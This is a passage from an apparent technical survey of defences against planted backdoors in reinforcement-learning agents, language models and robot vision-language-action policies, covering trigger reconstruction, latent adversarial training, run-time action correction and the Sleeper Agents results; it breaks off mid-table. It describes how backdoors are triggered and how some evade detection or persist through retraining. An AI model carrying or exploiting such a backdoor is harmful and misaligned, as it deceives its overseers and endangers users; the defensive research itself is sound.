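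The defender then adds $\Delta$ to every observation in a clean environment and measures the reward the agent earns. If the agent is backdoored, the prediction rises but the real reward collapses. For a clean agent, adding $\Delta$ should raise the real reward or have little effect. Chen and colleagues divide the change in real reward by the largest difference possible in that environment, and flag the agent if the result is −0.9 or lower.

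That threshold would miss the sorting arm's backdoor. Suppose each run has ten parts, half of them metal, and the arm normally scores 9.6. With the tape measure in view, it still sorts the plastic parts correctly, so it might score 4.8. The change is (4.8 − 9.6)/10, or −0.48, and the arm passes. A defender worried about selective failures would need a less extreme threshold and have to accept more false alarms.

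For each attack, Chen and colleagues tested five backdoored and five clean policies. The detection score, F1, combines the share of flagged policies that had backdoors with the share of backdoored policies that the test detected. It was 1.0 in one team game and 0.909 in the video game Qbert, but only 0.667 in the humanoid blocking game, the same score as flagging all ten policies.

Their first attempt at removal was ordinary adversarial training with the reconstructed trigger and the true reward. It protected the agent from the reconstruction but often left it vulnerable to the real trigger. The final method first finds the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger and resets their weights to zero. It then retrains the whole policy:

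$$\max_{\phi}\ \eta(\pi_\phi,\Delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(s)\,\|\,\pi'(s)\big)\le\epsilon_1$$

The first term is the true reward that the retrained policy $\pi_\phi$ earns with the reconstructed trigger present. The constraint limits how far the retrained policy's action probabilities can move from those of the original policy $\pi'$ on clean observations, as measured by KL divergence.

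Resetting the neurons made retraining much more effective. In the team game, the real trigger had cut the win rate to 1.3%. Retraining raised it to 90.7% with the reset and 6.7% without it. In the blocking game, the figures were 46.7% with the reset and 29.5% without it. These results suggest that a defender can't count on inaccurate trigger reconstructions being good enough for retraining reinforcement-learning agents, as Neural Cleanse's were for an image classifier.

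BIRD restored most of the lost performance across its tests. In Breakout, for example, the score with the trigger present rose from 8 to 269. Performance without the trigger sometimes fell, from 610 to 529 in Space Invaders and from 49.7% to 44.2% in the ant race.

BIRD needs the policy, its value network and a clean environment, but no episodes in which the trigger appeared. A buyer may not receive the value network, though, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could replace it with a harmless one.

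### Starting from episodes that went wrong

*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) makes nearly the opposite assumptions. Its method, which the paper calls a postmortem defence, doesn't require a clean environment, but it does need recorded episodes in which the trigger appeared and the agent failed. In the video game Pong, 20 failed episodes and 180 successful ones were enough. Twenty failures by the sorting arm might mean some misplaced parts, but a robot carrying a knife could injure someone the first time it fails.

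SHINE looks for the trigger in two stages. It first trains a model to predict each episode's final reward from what happened at each step, and picks out the steps that contributed most to the failures. It then looks for the part of the observation that explains the agent's actions at those steps. In simplified form, it chooses a mask $m$ by

$$\max_m\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t\odot m)\big] - \lambda\,R(m)$$

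The mask keeps some features of the observation $s_t$ and blanks out the rest, and $R(m)$ penalises keeping too many. The best mask keeps the fewest features that still make the policy choose the same action $a_t$. If the arm turns right even when the mask hides everything but the tape measure, the tape measure is probably the trigger.

The defender then retrains the agent in the environment where the trigger still appears from time to time. The aim is to raise the reward there while limiting the KL divergence from the original policy, both overall and on observations that don't contain the identified trigger. Over two video games, one team game and one race, this gave the following results:

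| Game | Trigger, before | Trigger, after | No trigger, before | No trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (score) | −0.01 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Space Invaders (score) | 108 | 833 | 685 | 835 |
| Team game, QMIX (wins) | 19.6% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Race, ants (wins) | 16.2% | 52.4% | 52.0% | 52.9% |

The QMIX algorithm trained the team. Finding the trigger took about 12 hours, and retraining took about 5. The method did little harm to agents that had no backdoor.

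Ordinary retraining in the same environment, without trying to identify the trigger, also helped, raising the triggered score in Space Invaders to 639 and the win rate in the ant race to 37.6%. It worked much better than fine-tuning without the trigger, because during retraining the agent loses reward whenever it takes the bad action. But in Pong it cut the score without the trigger from 0.68 to 0.29, a drop that SHINE avoided.

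### What the performance bound guarantees

SHINE's authors back up their limit on KL divergence with a theorem. If $\pi$ is the original policy and $\hat\pi$ the retrained one, they state that the difference in clean reward satisfies

$$|\eta(\pi)-\eta(\hat\pi)|\ \le\ C\,\max_s\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot|s)\big)$$

for some constant $C$. BIRD relies on nearly the same inequality. As written, however, it can't hold for small changes. Suppose a policy picks the correct bin 50% of the time, and retraining lowers this to 49%. The success rate has changed by 0.01 and the KL divergence is about 0.0002. If retraining lowers it only to 49.9%, the change in success is ten times smaller but the divergence is a hundred times smaller. No fixed $C$ can cover changes of every size.

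A correct bound uses the square root of the divergence and is much looser. At the limit of 0.01 that Yuan and colleagues used, the success rate of a single 50-50 decision could still fall by about 7 percentage points, and an episode contains many decisions. The theorem also uses the largest divergence over all clean observations, while the algorithm limits only the average. Limiting the divergence is still sensible, but the measured scores are better evidence of preserved clean performance than the theorem is.

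### How the methods compare

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, compared BIRD and SHINE with their own defence, which corrects the agent's actions while it runs and leaves its weights alone. The defender first records clean runs and calculates the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the probability that the policy gives to each action $k$. During use, the method calculates a drift score at every step:

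$$\mathrm{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k\Big(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\varepsilon}\Big)^2$$

$p_{t,k}$ is the current probability of action $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the score exceeds the 95th percentile of the clean runs for five steps in a row, the method replaces the agent's action with 50% probability at each step, using the most common action at that point in the clean runs.

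The table gives average scores for the video games and win rates for the others. The trigger is absent only in the first column. QMIX and COMA are algorithms for training teams.

| Game | No trigger | No defence | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 33.1 | 404.0 | 570.9 | 517.8 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 114.1 | 653.2 | 951.5 | 783.2 |
| Seaquest | 1662.8 | 141.2 | 1630.8 | – | 1656.1 |
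| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | – | 17.9 | 18.2 |
| Blocking game | 48.7% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 47.2% | 47.8% |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 29.3% | 35.8% | 36.6% |
| Race, ants | 49.9% | 18.8% | 42.4% | 45.2% | 49.7% |
| Team game, QMIX | 99.1% | 21.9% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Team game, COMA | 95.1% | 35.7% | 93.6% | 88.1% | 94.2% |

SHINE does very well against patches in the video games. Against the sequential triggers in the three competitive games, it is within a percentage point of BehaviorGuard in two and 4.5 points behind in the ant race, so the table hardly supports Yu and colleagues' claim that SHINE struggles with these triggers.

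Their tests of more advanced attacks show a clearer difference between the defences, measured by the share of lost performance each one restored. In one test, a patch moved around the four corners of the video-game screen over four steps, and the agent misbehaved only afterwards. BIRD restored 0.74 of the lost performance, SHINE 0.88 and BehaviorGuard 0.98. When the trigger was a sequence of actions in a team game, the figures were 0.82, 0.84 and 0.95. The methods that reconstruct a trigger therefore work less well against sequential triggers, but they still restore most of the lost performance.

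SHINE's results warrant some caution. *Plan2Cleanse* reports a failed attempt to reproduce SHINE's published performance on video games, even after correspondence with SHINE's first author. Yu and colleagues report strong results for SHINE, but for the team of agents trained with QMIX, their figures for three simpler defences match those in SHINE's paper to the decimal, so the two sets of results may not be fully independent.

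BehaviorGuard is also much faster, taking 35 minutes for calibration and 1,000 episodes of use, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.8 hours for SHINE. But it chooses replacement actions by step number, regardless of what is happening. This may work in video games that unfold in much the same way each time, and it could explain how a triggered agent in Breakout outscored the normal one. On the sorting arm, the usual action at step 40 might be to close the gripper in the middle of the tray, even if the current part is near the edge. Run-time defences for VLA models correct the camera image instead.

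### Backdoors that leave the reward looking normal

BIRD's search depends on the attacker having used unusually high rewards during training. The attack by Rathbun, Oprea and Amato keeps its false rewards within the normal range, so the value network's predictions for triggered observations should stand out less. In Yu and colleagues' tests against this kind of attack, BIRD restored only 0.64 of the lost performance and SHINE restored 0.72. BehaviorGuard, which ignores rewards, restored all of it. An attacker could train the policy to keep its action probabilities close to normal, and Yu and colleagues haven't yet tested their method against that.

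The harm may also be too brief to affect the total reward much. PolicyCleanse looks for a collapse that builds up over dozens of steps, but an action-level backdoor can produce a single bad action, such as Ma and colleagues' example of a self-driving car making one sharp turn at a critical moment. Testing the same trigger on an empty road might barely lower the reward, so the defender has to try candidate triggers at the moments when one wrong action would matter most.

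The reward does not capture every harm. The sorting arm gets its point for putting a metal part in the left bin even if it swings the part past a worker's face, and a search guided by that reward would rate the run as perfect. *Plan2Cleanse* allows the defender to define failures directly, such as a humanoid falling over or a phone losing its connection, and to search for triggers that cause them. The sorting arm's engineers could penalise entering the space where people stand, moving too fast or gripping too hard, but the search would still miss any harm they did not list.

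BIRD needs a value network, which a VLA model trained only on demonstrations usually lacks. The engineers could instead score each run by whether the arm completed its task without breaking any of their safety rules. They could then use a search like those in PolicyCleanse or *Plan2Cleanse* to choose where objects go on the bench, rather than an opponent's moves. All the results above come from simulated games and a simulated wireless network, so nobody yet knows how many runs such a search would need on a real arm.

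## Altering internal activations when the trigger is unknown

A defender who searches for triggers among pixels, objects or an opponent's moves may find the wrong ones, and training against those can do harm. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors that made a language model misbehave when its prompt contained a certain tag or indicated that the year was 2024. They then generated prompts that drew out the bad behaviour without the real trigger, and trained the model to behave well on them. The training did not remove the backdoor and could teach the model to recognise the real trigger more precisely.

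### How the wrong triggers can sharpen the right one

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the sorting arm's backdoor responds to two features of an object on the bench: whether it is green ($g$) and whether it has the round case of a tape measure ($c$). Each is 0 or 1, and the probability that a metal part goes to the right bin is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z = 6g+8c-5$$

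The engineers don't know about the tape measure, but they discover that a green ruler often sends metal parts the wrong way. They train on frames with green rulers, labelled "left bin", until the weight on $g$ drops from 6 to 0.

| Object on the bench | Wrong bin, before training | Wrong bin, after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Green ruler | 73% | 0.7% |
| Green tape measure | 99.99% | 95% |

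No ruler has a round case, so $c$ is 0 in every training frame and the weight on it stays at 8. The training has narrowed the backdoor's trigger from green objects in general to the tape measure. Because the ruler now has no effect, the engineers have also lost their best clue.

Training could also lower the constant in the formula, which would weaken the tape measure's effect. But the constant would have to fall from −5 to below −8 before the arm usually sorted correctly with the tape measure in view, and the loss on ruler frames is already close to zero. So the outcome depends on details of the training that the objective doesn't control.

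In later experiments, too, the outcome depended heavily on the model and the training data. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the tag experiment on Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, but tested ordinary fine-tuning instead of adversarial training. Fine-tuning on normal, helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of three 70-billion-parameter models and failed on the other two. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate stopped the backdoor in all three, with a moderate loss of general ability. Neither method worked on one of the smaller models.

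The pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in fine-tuning and returned as fine-tuning continued. The replication casts doubt on whether such backdoors are generally hard to remove, but it didn't test whether adversarial training makes them respond more precisely to their triggers.

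### Changing the activations instead of the input

Latent adversarial training avoids having to find an input that resembles the trigger. It changes the network's activations, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the network at a chosen layer. The first part, $f_\theta$, turns an input $x_i$ into activations, and the second part, $g_\theta$, turns those into an output. The objective is

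$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This is the usual adversarial-training objective, except that the defender adds the change $\delta_i$ to the activations, and $\epsilon$ limits its size. Casper and colleagues want the model to resist triggers that nobody has thought to simulate. They don't expect a real attacker to have access to the activations.

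The advantage is easiest to see in a case where one neuron in the sorting arm's network detects the tape measure. Its activation is $h=\max(0,\,s-5)$, where $s$ measures how much some part of the frame looks like a tape measure. With a metal part on the tray, the left bin's lead over the right bin is $2-3h$.

In a clean frame, $s$ is 1 and $h$ is 0, so the lead is 2. A pixel search might raise $s$ to 2 or 3, but $h$ stays at 0 and the lead doesn't change, so the search has no signal to guide it. If the defender adds 1 to $h$ directly, the lead drops to −1 and the arm chooses the wrong bin. Training then reduces the neuron's influence on the choice.

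If the simulated change is too small, the backdoor can survive training. Suppose the real tape measure gives $s=7$ and $h=2$. If training cuts the neuron's weight from 3 to 1.5, the arm withstands the simulated change, with a lead of 0.5, but fails when the tape measure appears, with a lead of −1. If training cuts the weight to 0.5, the arm withstands both. The defender therefore wants $\epsilon$ to be at least as large as the real trigger's effect on the activations, but doesn't know how large that effect is.

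A very large $\epsilon$ wastes model capacity, because it trains the model to handle many combinations of activations that never arise from a real input. Casper and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping every altered activation between the lowest and highest values found across all neurons in the current batch. With a separate range for each neuron, the search could never activate a neuron that is inactive in every clean example, such as the tape-measure detector.

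### What the untargeted version achieved

Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Four used patches, and four used natural features that already appeared in some photographs. They then fine-tuned the classifier on clean images in three ways: with adversarial changes to the pixels, with adversarial changes to the activations, and with random changes to the activations.

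For each method, they trained several versions and plotted clean accuracy against accuracy with the trigger present. They measured success by the area under the best trade-offs. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than pixel training did for the patches, but by only 1.5% more for the natural features. A tape measure on a bench is more like a natural feature than a pasted patch, so the smaller gain is probably the better guide for the sorting arm.

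The advantage was also small, at 1.0%, in a classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured. The comparison there was with changes to the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input. Each of the eight backdoors was a single mislabelled passage repeated 250 times in the training data.

Casper and colleagues also found settings in which adversarial training made a backdoored language model more susceptible to its trigger, whether they altered the inputs or the activations. Searching over activations therefore doesn't rule out the failure seen in *Sleeper Agents*. As in a search over pixels, the most damaging change to the activations may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

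Choosing the layer is also difficult. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept those that gave good clean and robust performance. In language models, these were usually fairly early layers. A defender who has never seen the trigger can measure clean performance but not robustness to that trigger.

### Steering toward the unwanted behaviour

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give the search a more specific aim. They pair each prompt $x_i$ with a good answer $y_i$ and a bad answer $\tilde y_i$. The search looks for the change that makes the bad answer most likely:

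$$\delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

The defender then updates the model to give the good answer despite that change:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i^*),\,y_i\big)$$

Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its results to a running set of numbers called the residual stream. The search alters this stream only at the positions that belong to the prompt, because the good and bad answers contain different words. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from changing several layers at once, each with its own limit, than from changing one. They settled on four evenly spaced layers, and alternated this training with ordinary training on harmless data to keep the model stable.

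They tested the method on five language models that other researchers had backdoored. Each model gave safe answers until a secret keyword appeared in the prompt, then helped with harmful requests. The baseline defence was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table gives the scores for four of the backdoors with the real keyword in the prompt. For the last two columns, the defender also trained on keywords that testers had reconstructed while trying to find the real one.

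| Backdoor | No defence | DPO | DPO + latent | DPO, reconstructed keywords | DPO + latent, reconstructed keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 |
| B | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 |
| C | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 |
| D | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 |

Training on reconstructed keywords without latent changes left three of the four models with negative scores. Latent training did much better even without keywords, and slightly better again with them. On the fifth model, DPO alone made the backdoor stronger, with a score of −12.71, but latent training with the reconstructed keywords raised the score to 2.43.

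Adding latent changes to DPO had little effect on the models' general ability, lowering their scores on a broad test of knowledge by less than one percentage point. On prompts without the keyword, the safety score was sometimes slightly lower than with DPO alone, but Sheshadri and colleagues found no substantial evidence of harm.

After latent training without reconstructed keywords, the real keyword still made model C's answers considerably less safe. The model's average score was 3.95 on prompts without the keyword and 0.00 on prompts with it. These averages don't show how often the backdoor still works.

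Sheshadri and colleagues go further than their evidence when they suggest that latent adversarial training is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem", because they tested neither the original sleeper-agent models nor any model with 10 billion parameters or more. They say only that their results support, but don't confirm, the idea that the method removes the circuitry behind a bad behaviour instead of suppressing it.

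In another experiment, they used several methods to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, then retrained it repeatedly on a single batch of two examples. This recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance for methods without latent changes and 59.9% for methods with them. If backdoors behave similarly, latent training would make them harder, but far from impossible, to revive.

### Knowing roughly what the harm looks like

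The defender in these experiments didn't know the trigger but did know what kind of behaviour it caused. Sheshadri and colleagues took their harmful answers from a separate dataset, so the defender needed no examples of the backdoor in action. Suitable answers are easy to find when the backdoor makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests, because people have collected many of them. But a search for harmful answers could easily miss a backdoor that made the model recommend a particular company's products.

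A defender who can't describe the behaviour could return to the untargeted search. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the targeted and untargeted versions against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The untargeted version did about as well against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

SANDE, a defence covered in the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), also depends on partial knowledge, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger must know at least part of the response it produces. The defender first learns a soft prompt, a string of numerical vectors that has the same effect on the model as the trigger, then keeps those vectors fixed while training the model to answer properly when they are present. SANDE greatly reduced attack success on a backdoor modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, but it handles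 only one trigger.

### Later tests on language models

BEEAR, a defence from 2024, looks for one change to a language model's internal representations that produces the unwanted behaviour on many prompts. It then trains the model to behave safely when that change is applied. The search is targeted, and the perturbation is shared across prompts, much like the shared pixel change in I-BAU.

BEEAR performed poorly in a November 2026 test. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) reports that it reduced the success rate of an ordinary fine-tuned backdoor in Qwen3.5-9B from 99.0% to 58.7%. This backdoor was the paper's baseline for comparison, not the new attack it proposes.

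Tuning may be part of the explanation. The researchers used the learning rate originally chosen for BEEAR on a different model, Mistral, and left BEEAR's other settings as released. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their own method was sensitive to the dataset, the layers and the size of the change.

Attack success is much lower in the reported results of some defences that rely on known backdoors. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses backdoors known to the defender to eliminate unknown ones, and its approach is related to that of *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*. After the defence, average attack success was between 2.92% and 5.88% on three language models, with triggers ranging from one word to a whole paragraph. Latent adversarial training was tested on different models and attacks, so these results don't establish that the approach is better.

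### Calculating the trigger's effect in an image classifier

In an image classifier, the defender can calculate a likely substitute for the trigger's internal effect instead of searching for it step by step. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* does this at the last layer before the class scores. A trigger-activated change is the average difference that the trigger makes to each neuron:

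$$\mathrm{TAC} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(x+\text{trigger})-h(x)\big]$$

Here $h(x)$ is the vector of activations at that layer. The defender has no triggered images, so the method looks for the smallest shift $s_k$ that would make the classifier assign every clean image to class $k$:

$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\|s_k\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top\big(h(x_i)+s_k\big)\ge 0\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\neq k$$

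The vector $w_k$ holds the weights that turn activations into a score for class $k$. Each condition requires class $k$ to score at least as high as another class $j$ on image $i$. Since the scores depend linearly on the activations, a standard solver can find the exact minimum, which is rarely possible when searching over pixels.

As in Neural Cleanse, the attacker's class should be unusually easy to reach. The method scores each class by how many standard deviations its shift's length is above or below the average for all classes. On CIFAR-10, it flags a class that scores below −2. The attacker's class scored between −2.35 and −2.92 across six attacks, while the lowest score in a clean model was −1.48.

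The defender then fine-tunes the classifier on clean images, both unmodified and with the flagged class's shift added to their activations, using the correct labels for both. With 5% of the training data available for the repair, average attack success on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.7% to 2.4%, and accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. On road signs, attack success also fell to 2.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The hardest trigger to remove on CIFAR-10 was a simple patch, which still worked 10.9% of the time after the repair.

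Other defences were competitive. SAU, an adversarial method, reduced average attack success to 1.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on road signs, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 90.0%. Zhu and colleagues later found that its repairs were easy to undo.

The method assumes that the attacker has chosen only one target class, because its test can miss backdoors when there are two. With ten classes, a single small shift can score as low as −3. If two classes have equally small shifts, each lowers the average and widens the spread, so neither can score below $-\sqrt{8/2}=-2$. The test would then flag neither class, however obvious the backdoors were. The paper leaves attacks with several target classes to future work.

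### What a robot version would need

Nobody appears to have published a test of latent adversarial training against a planted backdoor in a robot policy. The nearest work alters inputs or actions rather than activations. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, train a VLA model's visual encoder to produce similar activations for clean images and images with an adversarial patch. Their defense targets accidental weaknesses rather than planted backdoors. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, train VLA models against worst-case noise in the actions and against changes to the inputs.

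*LCLA* (2026) alters a robot policy's activations, but only to test the policy, which steers a robot to a destination. The researchers added random noise to the activations that feed the policy's action layers. The success rate was 100% at a noise level of 1, 88% at level 2 and 75.5% at level 3.

That is encouraging for everyday errors but is weak evidence about backdoors, because random noise spreads over every direction in activation space. In a layer with 256 neurons, noise with a standard deviation of 1 has a total length of about 16, but a length of only about 1 along any particular direction. An adversarial search with the same total length could put all 16 into the direction that sets off the backdoor.

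To use the targeted method on the sorting arm, the engineers would need examples of harmful motion instead of harmful text. A harmful answer is usually recognisable from its words and the question, but the same seven numbers that move the gripper to the right are correct for a plastic part and wrong for a metal one. The unwanted action therefore has to depend on the frame.

The engineers could record metal and plastic parts in the same positions on the tray, then use the plastic part's action as the unwanted action for the metal part. Only frames after the grasp would be useful, because until then the arm makes the same movements for both. If $a_i$ is the correct action and $\tilde a_i$ the unwanted one, the search over metal-part frames would be

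$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta)-\tilde a_i\big\|^2$$

and the training step would reduce the distance to $a_i$ with $\delta^*$ in place. The frames share one $\delta$ because a physical trigger stays in view. The engineers would run a separate search for plastic parts, since a backdoor that misdirects metal parts may leave plastic ones alone. This would cover the tape measure's effect, but not a backdoor that makes the arm pick up a knife.

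Choosing which layers to change is harder in a VLA model than in a language model, because a VLA model's inputs can enter at different points. Changes confined to the visual encoder can't imitate a trigger in the joint angles if those enter the network later. Changing a layer after all the inputs are combined would cover both visual and joint-angle triggers, but close to the output, the activations may contain little more than the decision. A large enough change there could replace "metal" with "plastic" and leave the policy no way to recover the right answer. Training against such a change would teach the policy to guess, as would training it with a patch covering the part. A reasonable place to start would be to change evenly spaced layers, with a small separate limit on the change to each, as in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments.

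The exact calculation used for image classifiers would not carry over directly. Suppose the arm's last layer computes its action as $a=Wh+b$, where $W$ has independent rows. The smallest shift in $h$ that changes the action by $\Delta a$ is

$$s = W^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}\Delta a$$

The size of the shift depends only on the last layer's weights, so it is the same for every frame. In a classifier, it shows how close clean images are to the attacker's class, but in this robot policy it gives no such information. The engineers would have to look for the backdoor in earlier layers, where the network is not linear and the search is again only approximate.

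## What adversarial training gains and costs on robots

Researchers have adversarially trained several VLA models and mobile-robot controllers, but none had a planted backdoor. The training covered camera interference, printed patches, unusual lighting and small changes to every pixel, all of which exploit weaknesses that nobody created on purpose. The results still show whether a robot policy can learn to work despite an altered image, and how much the training reduces its performance under normal conditions.

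### Training against camera interference

An attacker can disturb a robot's camera without touching the robot. In *Phantom Menace* (AAAI 2026), Lu, Chen and colleagues simulated six ways of doing so. Two use lasers, two use electromagnetic interference, one projects a false picture, and one uses ultrasound to make the image stabiliser blur the frame. The researchers first fine-tuned four VLA models on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. They then continued training with simulated attacks applied to 30% of the data, picking the type and strength of attack at random rather than searching for the worst case.

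The table gives average task success over the four LIBERO suites. The attacked columns also average over the six attacks, all at medium strength. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that adds a wrist camera and readings of the arm's position.

| Model | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 73.7% | 27.7% | 50.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 96.4% | 86.6% | 95.8% |
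| π0 | 94.2% | 91.8% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 85.8% | 82.0% | 84.2% |

OpenVLA gained the most because it had the most room to improve. Its success rate under ultrasound blur rose from almost zero to 44.4%, but under light projection it rose only from 42.5% to 45.2%. The paper reports that success on clean inputs fell by about 3%, which fits OpenVLA, but the average loss across all four models was 1.4 percentage points. The one large drop was for π0 on the suite of long tasks, from 85.2% to 77.4%.

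Lu and colleagues describe the gains as robustness to "out-of-distribution" disturbances, but they tested the retrained models only in simulation and only on the same six types of attack used in training. They did test the original models on a real Franka arm, where the models did far worse than in simulation. Under the strongest simulated light projection, π0-fast succeeded in 84% of trials, but on the arm it failed all ten. The real task was different, and the researchers had only an hour of demonstrations for it, so the attack may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a gain measured against a mild simulated attack may not hold against the real one.

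### Training against patches

Xu and colleagues retrained only OpenVLA's visual encoder and left the language model and action decoder alone. Their patch covers about 5% of the image. With $E_0$ for the original encoder and $E$ for the retrained one, the objective is

$$\min_{E}\ \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\alpha\,\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|^2+(1-\alpha)\,\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\|^2\Big]$$

Here $v$ is a clean frame and $v\oplus\delta$ is the same frame with the patch $\delta$ on it. The first term trains the encoder to keep producing the original encoder's features for clean frames. The second trains it to produce those same features when the patch is added. The weight $\alpha$, set to 0.5, balances the two terms. The training needs no action labels because the target is the original encoder's output.

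At each training step, the search changes the patch slightly to push the patched image's features away from the clean image's and weaken the match between image and instruction. The patch restarts from random noise every 1,000 steps so that the encoder doesn't overfit to one pattern. The table gives average success over the four LIBERO suites.

| Patch in view | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 73.3% |
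| Random noise | 53.3% | 72.9% |
| The attack used in training | 0% | 34.2% |
| UPA, not used in training | 2.6% | 38.6% |
| UADA, not used in training | 2.6% | 21.7% |

Xu and colleagues tested two unseen attacks, and the protection carried over to both, though these were also optimised patches of the same size. The averages combine very different results across tasks. With the training attack in view, the retrained model succeeded in 60.6% of trials on the Spatial suite but only 8.8% on the suite of long tasks.

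OpenVLA models retrained with the defence from Xu's group failed almost every trial against a different patch from the one used in training. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) designed this patch in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* to draw the model's attention away from the gripper and the target object. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested it on the retrained models in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, the models succeeded in 2.8% of trials on the Goal suite and 1.0% on the long tasks, compared with 60.4% and 27.6% against the attack used in training.

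The 60.4% figure is puzzling because Xu's group had measured only 26.1% for the same model, suite and type of attack. The retest used patches optimised against the original policy, which may be less effective against the retrained one. When Zhang and colleagues optimised new patches against a retrained OpenVLA-OFT, its success rate on the long tasks fell from 85.2% to 43.8%.

*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* also proposes a broader defence, SARF. Besides keeping the features stable, it trains the encoder so that the parts of the model that produce the action attend to the same places as in the clean image. It also preserves the relations between features of the objects mentioned in the instruction. With the attention patch in view, SARF cut OpenVLA's average failure rate from 100% to 28.6%, and it preserved clean performance. On a real PiPER arm, it raised success from 23% to 65%. The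 same group designed the patch and the defence, but SARF also did better than the earlier method against the earlier attack, with 74.6% success on the Goal suite.

### What carries over to a planted backdoor

These results show that a VLA model can learn to largely ignore something in its camera image without losing much of its ordinary skill, so this part of the backdoor defence looks feasible. If the sorting arm's encoder gave the same features with or without the tape measure in view, the rest of the policy could not react to the tape measure, even if the backdoor were in the language model or the action decoder.

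The same training is much less certain to make the encoder ignore the tape measure, because poisoned demonstrations have trained the policy to respond to it. Classifier studies by Weng's and Gao's groups found that adversarial training can strengthen a planted trigger as well as weaken it. None of these VLA studies measured a backdoor's attack success before and after the training.

The patches also look unlike most triggers. Xu and colleagues noticed that all the optimised patches contained patterns that resembled a robot arm, and suggested that the encoder had overfitted to the arm's appearance. If they are right, training against these patches may mainly teach the encoder to ignore such patterns, without changing how it responds to a trigger such as a tape measure.

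An attacker who has planted a backdoor cannot change its trigger after the defender retrains the model, whereas an attacker using a patch can optimise it again. This favours the defender, so the results for patches made against the original policy may be the closer comparison for backdoors. The defender loses this advantage if the attacker expected the defence and planted the backdoor to survive it.

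Robustness to altered camera images may not extend to the policy's other inputs. Guo and colleagues' RobustVLA study tested an existing defence that finds the image regions a model is most sensitive to and paints over the irrelevant ones. The defence raised success by an average of 4.0% under visual disturbances but gave no improvement under disturbances to actions, instructions or the physical environment.

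A fairly simple direct test would be to take an OpenVLA model with the red-mug backdoor from *BadVLA*, retrain its encoder against patches, and count failures with the mug in view. Researchers should also put a real obstacle, such as a toolbox, in the arm's way to check whether the retrained encoder leaves every unfamiliar object out of its features.

### A robot that misreads gestures

The clean losses on VLA models are mostly small, but earlier experiments on mobile robots found much larger ones. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a robot that follows a person at a distance of about one metre. One network recognises hand gestures from a camera and starts or stops the following. A second network turns readings from a lidar, a laser rangefinder, into movement.

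The researchers trained the gesture network against worst-case changes of 0, 1 or 2 brightness levels per pixel. They then ran the robot through seven scenarios, such as following in direct sunlight, and counted the misread gestures that switched it on or off.

| Largest pixel change in training | Accuracy on attacked training images | Accuracy on clean validation images | Misread gestures |
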